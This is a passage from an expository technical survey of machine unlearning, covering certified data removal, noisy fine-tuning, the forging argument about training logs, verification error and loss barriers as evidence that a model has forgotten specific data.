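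w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, calculated on D′ at w*. If the model is trained with squared error, the function is quadratic and one step reaches its minimum exactly. The result is then the retrained model, so the certificate has ε = 0 without any noise.

In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, so the step misses slightly. At the lowest point the gradient would be zero, so the remaining gradient measures the miss. Guo and colleagues proved that its length is at most

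4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

In this formula, γ limits how fast the curvature of ℓ can change, and C limits the gradient from any one example. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, the bound simplifies to 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 10,000 remaining examples, the bound is 0.01 if λ = 0.1 and 1 if λ = 0.01.

A small difference between the weights after removal and those from retraining without the deleted example can still reveal that the example was used. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight is non-zero only if a particular example was in the training data. If removal shrinks that weight almost to zero, its non-zero value still shows that the example was there. A removal method therefore has to hide the remaining difference as well as make it small.

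The method hides it with noise that the developer adds during the original training, before anyone has asked for a deletion. The developer draws a random vector b and adds bᵀw to the function that training minimises. Suppose that after the Newton step a gradient u remains. The new weights are then the exact lowest point for D′ with the noise b − u in place of b. If b − u is nearly as probable as b, retraining could have produced these weights with nearly the same probability. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this gives (ε, δ)-unlearning when

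σ = cε′/ε, with δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2),

where ε′ is the bound on the length of u. For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4. At ε = 1 the noise must therefore be about 4.4 times the bound, and at ε = 0.1 about 44 times.

The misses add up over successive deletions, so the developer keeps a running total of their bounds and retrains from scratch when the total exceeds σε/c. Bounds calculated from the actual data were several orders of magnitude smaller than those from the worst-case formula, so they allowed many more deletions before retraining. The true misses were much smaller than even the data-based bounds.

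Guo and colleagues tested the method on a million photographs of scenes, training linear classifiers on features from a network trained on other pictures. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the classifiers could support more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. A deletion took 0.48 seconds and retraining took 124 seconds. In a test on handwritten digits, deleting oddly shaped digits required the largest corrections and deleting typical ones the smallest. This fits the earlier point that models memorise unusual examples more.

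In the photograph experiment, the certificate covers only the linear layer. If a deleted picture had also been used to train the feature network, its influence on that network would remain. Guo and colleagues also tried a feature network trained with differential privacy, which extends the guarantee to that network. On photographs of house numbers, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy at an ε of about 0.1. A network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7%.

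The method becomes harder to use as models grow. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that in high-dimensional problems, removing even one example with a single Newton step can require enough noise to damage the rest of the model. Two steps need far less noise. The Hessian also takes a lot of memory to store. According to *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), the memory needed by the similar method of Sekhari and colleagues grows with the square of the number of weights. For a small network with a million weights, that means 10¹² numbers, or about four terabytes at four bytes each.

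### What the guarantee costs for neural networks

A neural network's error surface has many low points, so a Newton step has no unique target. Koloskova and colleagues review earlier certificates for such surfaces and find that all of them assume a smooth loss, which excludes networks with some common units. Most also require the developer to know how smooth the loss is, and some still assume a single lowest point.

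The usual alternative, according to the survey *SoK* (2026), is noisy fine-tuning. In the version by Koloskova and colleagues, the developer first shrinks the original model's weights, if necessary, so that the weight vector has length at most C₀. The developer then trains the model on the retain set for T steps, at each step limiting the gradient's length to C₁ and adding Gaussian noise to every weight.

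The proof compares two runs of this process, one starting from the original model and the other from a retrained model. After the initial shrinking, the starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Neither run uses the forget set, so any influence it still has comes from the difference between the starting points. Limiting the gradients stops the runs from moving apart too quickly, and the noise gradually blurs the difference. The guarantee holds if the noise added to each weight at each step has variance

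σ² = 9 log(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁γT)²/(ε²T),

where γ is now the step size. The proof needs neither convexity nor smoothness, and any training method can have produced the original model.

If the noise is spread over many steps, training can repair the damage. It is simpler to add all the noise at once, with variance 8C₀² ln(1.25/δ)/ε² for each weight. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation is 9.7C₀. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector would be about 9,700 times as long as the longest weight vector allowed.

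The noise can destroy a model's accuracy even when it is spread out. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied noisy fine-tuning to a small image network on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% (random guessing would give 10%) and did not recover in 300 further steps of ordinary training.

Dolgova and Stich also give a reason to doubt that unlearning with any certificate of this type can be both accurate and much faster than retraining. The proof covers every pair of starting points, including a network with random weights. Suppose that T steps of unlearning from the original model end below 85% accuracy in only 1% of runs. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the same T steps from random weights must end below 85% in at most 2.7% of runs. But running those steps from random weights on the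 retain set amounts to retraining, so accurate and much faster unlearning would also provide a much faster way to retrain, which developers would presumably be using already. The argument applies only when the number of steps does not depend on the starting weights.

Their remedy is a weaker guarantee, which replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with a distance that the original and retrained models, trained with matched random seeds, exceed only with small probability ρ. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time. These changes greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits. But the certificate now depends on an estimated distance, and same-seed runs from scratch can end far apart. If a developer trained ten matched pairs and all of them stayed within the assumed distance, ρ could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Showing that ρ is below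 0.0001 would take about 30,000 pairs, which is far more computation than retraining once.

### Why the weights cannot confirm it

All these guarantees are about unlearning procedures. Each compares the probabilities of a procedure's possible results with those of retraining, and a released model is only one result. A good procedure and a useless one can produce the same weights, just as a fair coin and a biased one can both land heads, so nobody can tell from one model's weights which procedure produced them. When the guarantee is perfect, every set of weights is exactly as probable under unlearning as under retraining, so the weights give no evidence of which was used.

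Testers with access to many runs can estimate a lower limit on ε from trained models. For a single released model, an outsider needs evidence that the developer ran the certified procedure on the right forget set, that the model met the theorem's assumptions, and that the noise was random.

The noise also creates a conflict between checking and privacy. An auditor might reasonably ask for the unlearning seed to repeat the procedure, but the guarantee holds only against people who do not know the noise. In the method of Guo and colleagues, someone with the retain set and the vector b could calculate the remaining gradient u exactly, and u is the trace the noise was meant to hide. The developer can show a trusted auditor the seed but cannot publish it.

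Choosing among several runs can also weaken the guarantee. If a developer runs the procedure ten times and releases the model that performs best on the forget set, some models may become up to ten times as probable as the certificate allows. No one could tell from the released weights that there had been nine other models.

### The argument from forging

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, take the point about weights further. They consider a developer who wants to appear to have removed an example without changing the model. Their argument has these premises:

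1. On a common definition, a model has unlearned an example if training without that example could have produced its weights.
2. Networks usually learn from batches, and each step depends only on the average gradient over a batch. Different batches can have almost the same average.
3. A step that used the example may therefore have a near-twin that did not. If every such step has one, a training history without the example passes through the same weights.
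4. Anyone checking a training history must tolerate small mismatches, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

One set of weights can therefore count as both trained on the example and free of it. The original model may already meet the definition, in which case the developer does not have to do anything. A complete training log does not help, because a log that lists the substitute batches would pass the same check. Thudi and colleagues call this substitution "forging". They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that a developer's claim to have unlearned an example needs an outside audit of the algorithm actually used.

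They support the second premise with a theorem. If examples are drawn independently from one source, the averages of large batches are all close to the same value, so the probability of finding near-twins for a whole training history approaches 1 as the batches grow. In a small network for handwritten digits, they matched individual steps to within about 10⁻⁶ using batches of 1,000. They tested samples of steps and did not build a complete forged history. The theorem also allows the dataset to grow, so it does not show that a particular developer's data has such a twin.

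The first premise is the weakest. It treats weights as free of an example if retraining without it could produce them, however improbably, whereas (ε, δ)-unlearning compares probabilities. Under this stronger definition, the same weights arising with and without the example is not a contradiction. Perfect unlearning even requires it, since both distributions must give every model the same probability. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods have rigorous guarantees and ask only that someone verify their use, so their statement that forging "invalidates all existing approximate approaches" is too broad.

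Their answer to the probability objection is that a developer could choose batches with unequal probabilities, so that training without the example reached the same weights as often as training with it. But that would change the training recipe, and a developer who is allowed to change the recipe after seeing the result can make almost any model look typical.

Another reply is that the steps match only approximately. The check restarts each step from the weights recorded in the log, so errors never build up. Someone who trained on the substitute batches from the beginning, without these restarts, might finish with a different model. The experiments by Kwok and colleagues described earlier make this likely for mismatches early in training, when changing a single weight could be enough to make two runs diverge. A forged log therefore shows that each step is nearly consistent with the substitute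 data, but not that training on those data leads to the final weights. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, a verifier could also require a perfect match, which the theorem does not cover.

Doing nothing can be reasonable for a developer if the deleted example had little influence, because the original model may already come close to satisfying the data claim. However, a matching log does not measure that influence.

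Only the conclusion about evidence still holds after these replies. Neither the weights nor a log that the developer wrote can prove to a sceptic that removal took place.

### What evidence about the process can prove

Exact retraining gives ε = δ = 0 by construction, provided the developer did it. The guarantee covers only the examples in the forget set, so paraphrases and near-copies in the retain set keep their influence. The training recipe must also be independent of the forget set. If the developer chose the number of training steps by checking accuracy on the forget set, that choice retains a little information about those examples.

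Sharded training reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The deleted example has then played no part in training any of the current models.

Sekhari and colleagues describe the original sharding proposal as meeting a weaker standard than matching the reference distribution. The standard requires only that retraining could have produced the result. Ginart and colleagues explain how the difference can arise in a clustering method that also divides its data at random. Their guarantee of equal distributions holds if people's deletion requests are independent of the division. If someone who knows the division always deletes from the same part, the sizes of the parts no longer look random.

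Suppose a developer assigns 10,000 examples to ten shards at random, and 500 deletions then all fall in one shard of 1,000, leaving it with 500. If the developer had divided the remaining 9,500 examples afresh, each shard would have held about 950, with a standard deviation of 29, so a shard of 500 would be practically impossible. The deleted data are gone from the models, but the uneven shards still reveal a pattern in the deletions. Similar unevenness could arise without an attacker if a developer sharded by date or region and most deletion requests came from one period or region.

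Verifiable computation, a family of cryptographic methods, could replace trust in the developer's log. It proves that a stated program, run on stated data, produced a stated output, without the checker having to repeat the whole calculation. For retraining, the proof would show that a certain training program, run on a dataset the developer had committed to, produced the released weights. Thudi and colleagues consider this promising but insufficient. A developer could use the old model to find substitute data that reproduce it, then truthfully prove that training on the substitutes gives those weights. Ruling this out requires evidence of where the data came from and when the developer fixed the dataset. Thudi and colleagues also expect the checking to take more resources than ordinary users have, and suggest that a regulator might do it for them.

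For a certified procedure, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers without revealing them. It would then support the claim that this model came from a procedure with the stated ε and δ, but it would support only the data claim.

### Procedures that see only the forget set

Certified removal and noisy fine-tuning both need the retain set, or at least statistics calculated from it. Many procedures for language models avoid this requirement by using only gradients from the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses training by changing the weights to increase the error on those examples. The theorem by Yu and colleagues on models trained in different orders, mentioned earlier, concerns procedures of this type.

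The proof uses a linear model with more weights than examples. Training has two stages, on datasets A and B, and each stage penalises movement away from the weights that the previous stage reached. Many weight vectors fit the data about equally well, so the order A, B almost always leads to a different one from the order B, A. Call the difference between the two weight vectors g₀. Now apply gradient ascent with step size η to both models, using k forget-set examples with inputs X and targets y. Each step changes the weights θ to

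θ + (2η/k)Xᵀ(Xθ − y).

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y, so after t steps the difference is

g_t = (I + M)ᵗg₀, where M = (2η/k)XᵀX.

Multiplying by I + M stretches the difference between the two models in the directions that the forget set's inputs span and leaves it unchanged in all others, so the difference never shrinks. If each step stretches it by 1%, it is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and 145 times as large after 500. As the difference grows, so does the gap between the models' predictions. Once the average squared gap is more than four times the permitted squared distance from a retrained model, the two models cannot both be within that distance of the same retrained model.

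In this linear setting, gradient ascent makes each model's own error on the forget set grow exponentially, just as it does the differences caused by training order. Unless that error starts at exactly zero, even a single model eventually moves away from every fixed target. Training order matters because it creates a gap at the start that gradient ascent cannot close, however early the developer stops.

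In the language-model experiments, the forget set taught models to refuse unsafe requests. Yu and colleagues defined a forget score as the fall in the average log probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases after one pass of unlearning. These were the scores for Llama 1B, by the position of the refusal data among the four training stages:

| Procedure | First | Second | Third | Last |
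|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7.893 | 5.341 | 6.346 | 0.178 |
| NPO | 1.934 | 0.660 | 1.215 | 0.046 |
| SimNPO | 1.050 | 1.471 | 1.465 | 0.293 |

NPO and SimNPO are variants of gradient ascent with modified loss functions. If the logarithms are natural, gradient ascent made the refusals about 2,700 times less probable when the refusal stage came first, but only 1.2 times less probable when it came last. The last position gave the lowest score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and procedure, the exceptions being Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 14B, both with SimNPO.

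Training order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter model two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 prompts, as well as a refusal, and then unlearned one of the wordings. Only the targeted wording became less probable after four of the six training orders, but both wordings did after the other two.

Yu and colleagues compared the orders with one another but did not measure how far any of the models was from a retrained one, so the scores do not show which order gave the best unlearning. They repeated the main experiment with four seeds for Qwen 1.5B. The differences between orders persisted, although the spread between seeds grew as unlearning went on. They did not run this check on most of the other models.

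The theorem assumes the same retrained model is the target for both orders of the training stages. That seems too strict, since the order of the stages is part of the recipe that defines the target. A fairer comparison would give each model its own target, retrained on that model's history with the forget set deleted and the rest kept in order.

The problem remains in the experiments even when the reference keeps the order of the stages. The other three stages always came in the same order, so deleting the refusal stage leaves all four models with the same training recipe and therefore the same reference distribution. All four could match it only if retrained models differed from one another as much as these unlearned models do.

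The linear theorem leads to a similar conclusion. If the forget set is the whole of B, both histories reduce to training on A, so they have the same target. If it is only part of a stage, the two histories have different targets, but the distance between those targets is fixed. The distance between the unlearned models keeps growing, so after enough steps at least one of them must be far from its own target. The theorem and the experiments do not rule out that a short run could bring each model close to its own target, and they do not cover procedures that know the training history.

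A more recent result does not depend on the order of training. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies procedures that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Consider a learner that returns the smallest positive example it has seen. One dataset has positive examples at 3 and 4, and another at 3 and 90, so the learner returns 3 for both. Retraining without the 3 gives 4 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. The unlearning procedure receives identical inputs in both cases, so it must produce the same distribution of outputs, which cannot be close to both answers.

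Each dataset here has its own correct reference, so the objection about a single target does not apply. Radić and colleagues use the example to derive a lower limit on ε for procedures that leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete, a condition that excludes the trivial procedure of ruining every model. They prove that for the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no finite ε can hold for all datasets and deletion requests.

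They do not prove this for neural networks, and it cannot hold for every learner. A model that stored its whole training set could support any deletion, because the procedure could read the retain set out of the model and retrain. Whether the result holds depends on how much the model remembers. For simple threshold learners like the one above, Radić and colleagues show that supporting the deletion of up to m examples requires the model to hold on the order of m times as much information about its training data as it would under ordinary learning. A developer who wants to delete data later using only the model and the forget set may therefore have to train a model that memorises more of everyone's data.

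## Comparing weights

Few developers can offer a certificate for a neural network. A developer who can retrain once could instead compare the unlearned model with the retrained one, most directly by comparing their weights. Identical weights would mean identical behaviour, although, as the forging argument showed, they would not prove which data produced them. In practice the weights always differ, so a tester has to judge whether the difference is small enough to suggest that the unlearning worked.

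### Verification error

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, named this gap the verification error. (Thudi also led the work on forging.) If w″ are the weights of the unlearned model and w′ those of the retrained one, it is

v = ‖w″ − w′‖₂,

the square root of the sum of the squared differences. They recommended it because a small v limits many other differences. As v shrinks to zero, the two models' outputs on any fixed set of inputs converge.

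The measure is still in use. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for comparing unlearning methods on images, calculates the distance layer by layer and treats a smaller distance as a sign of better unlearning. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) defends measures based on loss and distance, arguing that they are standard practice and correlate strongly with practical privacy risks such as membership inference.

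Thudi and colleagues also proved a link between v and the distributions of models, but under strong assumptions. The proof assumes that both runs start from the same weights, and that the retrained run follows the original order of examples with every occurrence of the deleted example removed. It also assumes that each step uses one example, that the hardware's rounding errors add the same random noise to both runs, and that the unlearning update depends only on the starting weights and the order. The two models' probability densities then differ by at most L times the average v, where L is the steepest slope of the noise's density. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this limit is lower than the peak of the noise's density only when the average v is below about 1.6σ. Rounding noise is usually small, so v would have to be tiny for the theorem to guarantee much.

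The more useful part of the paper explains why the two runs separate. Let g_i(w₀) be the gradient that the i-th batch would give at the starting weights w₀, and let η be the step size. After t steps,

w_t ≈ w₀ − η Σ g_i(w₀) + terms that depend on the order.

The deleted example's share of the sum is easy to undo. The developer calculates its gradient at w₀ and adds it back once for each pass over the data. The remaining terms arise because each step calculates its gradient at weights that earlier steps have already moved, so the deleted example also affects every later step. With one example per step, removing these effects would cost at least as much as training. Thudi and colleagues estimated their size as

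e = η²σ‖w_t − w₀‖(t − 1)/2,

where σ now stands for the average of the loss's largest curvature over the steps. The estimate is zero after a single step and grows with the length of training, the step size and the distance the weights have travelled.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that covered 160 training set-ups, the correlation between e and the measured v was about 0.9. However, the reference models started from a checkpoint already trained for at least ten passes over the full data, including the batch to be removed, rather than being retrained from scratch. They then skipped that batch at the start of further training. The tests therefore measured how well a developer can undo one recent training step.

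Thudi and colleagues also added a training penalty that limits how far the weights move. For a small language model that classified film reviews, the penalty reduced v from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at 92%. But if the weights move less in every run, the original model probably ends up closer to the retrained one too. A fall in v is therefore evidence of better unlearning only if v has fallen relative to the distance between those two models.

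### When the distance is informative

The starting weights and the data order matter because they can move the final weights much further than the forget set does. As an invented example, suppose that the random choices in each run move the final weights 10 units in a different direction, and that training on the forget set moves them another 2 units in an unrelated direction. With millions of weights, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the squares of the distances add. Two models retrained with different seeds are then √(10² + 10²) = 14.14 units apart, and the original model is √(10² + 10² + 2²) = 14.28 units from either of them. Removing every trace of the forget set from the original model would shorten that distance by 1%.

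If the original and retrained runs share their random choices and stay close together, the pushes of 10 cancel. The original model is then 2 units from the retrained one, and perfect unlearning would reduce this distance to zero. In this case, the distance is a good measure of what remains.

A tester can get close to this second case when both runs start from the same checkpoint, use the same data order and train briefly. Training from scratch is rarely stable enough. Experiments by Kwok and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues showed that even with a shared checkpoint, a different data order can leave retrained models far apart. Long unlearning runs can widen this gap, as Yu and colleagues proved for gradient ascent on linear models.

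In *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) report a distance that is hard to interpret. They removed one party's contribution from a model that ten parties had trained by federated learning, which means training a shared model without pooling data. They warn that distances between weights can mislead, but still report one, divided by the length of the retrained model's weight vector. It is 0.032 in the text and 1.409 in a table for what appears to be the same procedure, and they don't explain the difference.

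The larger figure is almost exactly √2, the ratio for two unrelated vectors of equal length. The procedure limits its change to the weights to about 1% of the length of the original weight vector. If the vectors have similar lengths, the original model is therefore between about 1.40 and 1.42 from the retrained one, and the distance can hardly distinguish the model before unlearning from the model after it. If 0.032 is correct, the original model could be anywhere from 0.022 to 0.042 away, so the figure means little unless the original is measured too.

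The claimed link with membership inference is also doubtful. Thudi and colleagues compared v with a score for how confidently an attacker could identify the deleted example as training data, using 27 sets of models trained with different settings. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. Since distances from different training settings have different scales, the result does not rule out a stronger link within one setting, but a tester cannot infer privacy from the distance alone.

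### The same function with different weights

Even without any randomness from data order, weights are a poor description of what a network does, because many sets of weights give the same function. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Each is a ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. The input weights are (3, 0) for one unit and (0, 3) for the other, and both output weights are 1. The network calculates

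f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 3x₁) + max(0, 3x₂).

Swapping the two units only changes the order of the terms, so the function stays the same. But the list of weights changes from (3, 0, 0, 3, 1, 1) to (0, 3, 3, 0, 1, 1). Four of the weights change by 3, so the distance between the lists is √36 = 6. A network with every weight set to zero is √20, or about 4.5, from the first copy, so it has a lower verification error than the swapped network, even though the swapped network computes exactly the same function as the first copy.

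Averaging the weights of the two copies also fails. Both units of the averaged copy have input weights (1.5, 1.5). At the input (1, −1), each original copy outputs 3, but the averaged copy outputs 0 because the two terms cancel inside each unit.

The n hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, can be put in n! different orders without changing the network's function. This is called permutation symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a network with three layers of 512 units. The training seed determines which arrangement a run ends up in.

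ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a unit's input weights by a positive number c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the function unchanged. With c = 10, the first unit's weights become (30, 0) and 0.1, which moves the network a distance of about 27 in weight space. This distance has no upper limit because c can be arbitrarily large.

Rescaling can also make a small distance misleading. With c = 1,000, the unit has input weights (3000, 0) and an output weight of 0.001. Setting that output weight to zero moves the network's weights a distance of only 0.001, but it removes the unit's contribution.

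*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses such symmetries to move an unlearned model's weights away from the original's while preserving its predictions, so that an attacker who compares the two models learns less about the forget set. A developer can therefore increase the distance from the original model without removing anything.

### Loss barriers

The loss barrier, which Kwok and colleagues used to compare training runs, has a precise definition. For two sets of weights θ_a and θ_b with loss L, it is

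B = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L(λθ_a + (1 − λ)θ_b) − [λL(θ_a) + (1 − λ)L(θ_b)] }.

The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed steadily from one model's value to the other's. If B is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses this definition of B, while Ainsworth and colleagues subtract the plain average of the two losses. The two definitions give the same value when both models have the same loss.

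Suppose the correct output at (1, −1) is 3 and L is the squared error. Both copies of the small network have zero loss there, and the network with their average weights has a loss of 9. The barrier between the two copies is therefore 9, even though they compute the same function.

The barrier depends on the path as well as on the models. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found that curved paths of nearly constant low loss often connect separately trained networks. A common choice is

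φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_a + 2t(1 − t)θ_c + t²θ_b,

which runs from θ_a at t = 0 to θ_b at t = 1. Training adjusts only the control point θ_c, to keep the loss low along the curve. Straight paths need no such help, so they are stronger evidence that two models are related.

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutations of hidden units explain most of the barriers on straight paths between networks. They proposed that, with each network's units suitably reordered, most solutions that ordinary training finds would lie in a single low-loss region.

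Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to look for the right order of units. One pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. Another uses only the weights, and reorders the second network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the first's. Finding the best order for several layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm holds all layers but one fixed, finds the best order for that layer, and repeats with other layers until nothing changes. This usually takes seconds or minutes. The third method is the slowest but gave the best results. It searches for an order that lowers the loss of the network made by averaging the two networks' weights.

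After matching, the barrier disappeared for networks trained on handwritten digits and for very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, but it remained for ResNets of ordinary width. On ImageNet it fell by 67%. Matching also failed early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two good solutions that no reordering can connect, though ordinary training would be unlikely to find them. When matching fails on a realistic network, nobody can tell whether no suitable order exists or the algorithm missed one.

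A tester could match the units before measuring verification error, which would reduce the distance between the two small copies from 6 to 0. In a larger network, the distance after matching is only an upper limit on the smallest possible distance, and it still includes any differences from rescaling.

Later work has complicated the conjecture. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that if networks are wide enough, averaged models match the originals without any reordering. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in some multi-layer regression problems, the barrier on a straight path can be arbitrarily high even after permuting the first two layers.

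The small network illustrates how a barrier can grow without limit. Averaging its first unit with a copy rescaled by c changes that unit's output at (1, 0) from 3 to 3(2 + c + 1/c)/4. This is 9.1 for c = 10 and 76.5 for c = 100, even though the two networks being averaged always give the same output.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have further symmetries. For example, one can reorder whole attention heads or rotate the space through which layers pass information. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for more of these symmetries and found straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends the finding to much larger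 language models, but its results differ between two model families, Pythia and OLMo. The paper suggests that training data, starting weights and the course of training matter as well as size.

A barrier between two retrained models can reflect a real difference in function, an unmatched symmetry, or a network that is too narrow. A tester who finds a barrier between an unlearned model and a retrained one has to distinguish between these explanations and a fourth, that the unlearning failed.

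### Paths between unlearned models

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) applied these tools to unlearning. They tested language models on TOFU (the questions about invented authors), MUSE (removal of news articles and books) and WMDP (questions on hazardous knowledge such as cybersecurity). The unlearning procedures were gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. RMU disrupts the model's internal response to forget-set text. Cheng and Amiri also tested classifiers of pictures, biomedical text, and pictures paired with sentences.

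They adapted the idea of a barrier to the two aims of unlearning. Along a good path, the loss on the retain set should never rise above a straight line between its values at the endpoints, and the loss on the forget set should never fall below the corresponding line. In practice, they scored 16 evenly spaced models on each path using the usual benchmarks, and defined the barrier as how much worse a score became than at the worse endpoint.

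Smooth paths were common between models produced by the same procedure with different unlearning seeds. This is less surprising than a smooth path between separately trained networks, because both endpoints started from the same original model. Barriers were larger when the endpoints were trained in different ways. The largest barrier on forget-set scores averaged 8.8 when only one endpoint had seen examples in a planned order of difficulty, and 2.2 when both had. It averaged 8.1 when only one endpoint was trained with a method that uses curvature, and 1.2 when both were.

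Barriers also shrank as the models and the forget sets grew. These are the largest barriers for language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters:

| Forget set, as a share of the data | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Cheng and Amiri report that unlearning quality got worse as the paths became smoother. Anyone who took a low barrier as a sign of success would choose the bottom right corner. A path can be smooth because neither endpoint has forgotten much, in which case the models between them need not differ much either.

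Cheng and Amiri also drew straight lines between the weights of retrained and unlearned models. On forget-set scores, only NPO gave a smooth path, even when the retrained and unlearned models were equally useful on other tasks. They conclude that most procedures reach their results through different internal mechanisms from retraining. This conclusion relies on earlier work by Lubana and colleagues that linked straight low-loss paths to shared mechanisms.

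That conclusion requires a comparison with the barrier between two models retrained with different seeds, which the study does not report. If retrained models also have barriers between them, a barrier between an unlearned and a retrained model is not evidence that unlearning failed. Part of the evidence also comes from TOFU's p-values, which can change abruptly when the outputs change only slightly, so a jump along the path does not necessarily mean that the models work differently.

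On the MUSE books, the path from the gradient ascent model to each other procedure's model was smooth on the forget set. Cheng and Amiri take this to mean that all the procedures treat the forget set in similar ways. But gradient ascent does nothing to protect other abilities, and a badly damaged model can score near zero on the forget set with many different weights, which could also produce a smooth path.

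Models on the straight line from the weights of an original model to those of an unlearned one behaved much like the original for a large part of the way, and strong forgetting appeared only in certain regions. On MUSE, word-for-word reproduction of the text declined before the ability to answer questions about it. Cheng and Amiri describe this as "first suppress, then unlearn". The unlearning procedure need not have passed through any of these mixtures of weights, so it may have removed things in a different order. The finding still matters for testing because it means that a model can stop reciting a text and keep much of the knowledge in it.

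### What a low barrier would show

If a developer measures loss on ordinary test data and reports almost no loss barrier on the straight path from the unlearned model to a retrained model, this shows that the models between the two also work well on such data. The two endpoints may still behave differently on the forget set.

In the small network, suppose that x₂ is zero or negative in every retained example, and that the forget set is the single input (0, 1), with correct output 3. The second unit then outputs zero on the whole retain set, so changing its output weight from 1 to 0 has no effect there, and the barrier on the retain set is exactly zero. On the forget set, the same change lowers the output from 3 to 0.

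Measuring the barrier on the forget set would not reveal the problem either. At a fraction λ of the way along the path, the squared error is 9λ², which never exceeds 9λ, the linear interpolation between the endpoint errors. The formula with weighted endpoints therefore gives a barrier of zero again, although one model answers correctly and the other has lost the answer entirely. The distance between these two models is 1, compared with 6 between the two copies that behave identically.

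Trained networks show the same pattern. With RMU on the MUSE news articles, Cheng and Amiri found a path along which text reproduction, knowledge of the articles and retained knowledge all stayed nearly constant. But PrivLeak, which compares how well membership inference works on the unlearned model and on a retrained one, varied between −100 and +100, where zero is ideal. Models with nearly the same first three scores therefore differed greatly in what an attacker could infer about the forget set.

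Shi and Wang (2025), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, based an unlearning method on such variation. Their curve runs from the original model to one produced by an existing unlearning procedure. They train its control point so that models along the curve have low loss on the retain set and high loss on the forget set, then choose one of those models. On CIFAR-10, with a random tenth of the training pictures as the forget set, retrained models misclassified 10.5% of those pictures, the existing procedure's model 7.0%, and the chosen model 10.3%. The chosen model was 98.7% accurate on the retain set.

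The close match to retraining is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shi and Wang choose the model by comparing its forget-set accuracy with the original model's accuracy on unseen pictures, which is roughly the forget-set accuracy that retraining would give. More important for testing, the curve starts at a model that still has the forget set's full influence, so a path that preserves accuracy on the retain set can connect such a model to one that scores like a retrained model.

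Models trained on very different data can share a low-loss region too. Ainsworth and colleagues trained one network on 20% of the CIFAR-100 images from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the other fifty, and a second network on the rest. After they matched the two networks' units, a model with weights between theirs had a lower test loss than either. The networks shared no training images, so a low barrier cannot show that two models learned from the same data.

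Mahdavi and colleagues also tested their procedure on a model in which one party had planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. The trigger worked 84.4% of the time in the original model, 71.4% after unlearning and 9.6% after retraining. The unlearned and retrained models both had 72.6% accuracy on clean pictures, so a test that used only clean pictures could easily have missed the difference. The researchers did not measure a barrier in this experiment.

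A low loss barrier between the unlearned model and the original is equally hard to interpret. Many unlearning procedures change the weights only slightly, so the model stays in the original's low-loss region whether or not the unlearning succeeds. Leaving that region doesn't prove that the content was removed either, because reordering the hidden units creates a large barrier without removing anything.

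The developer can check whether a low barrier between the unlearned model and a retrained model is evidence of removal by measuring the barrier between the original model and the same retrained model. If all three models share a checkpoint, that barrier may well be low too, and then the unlearned model's low barrier is no evidence of removal. If the original model has a high barrier to the retrained model, while the unlearned model and other retrained models all have low ones, the result is some evidence of removal. The developer still has to test how the unlearned model behaves on the forget set.

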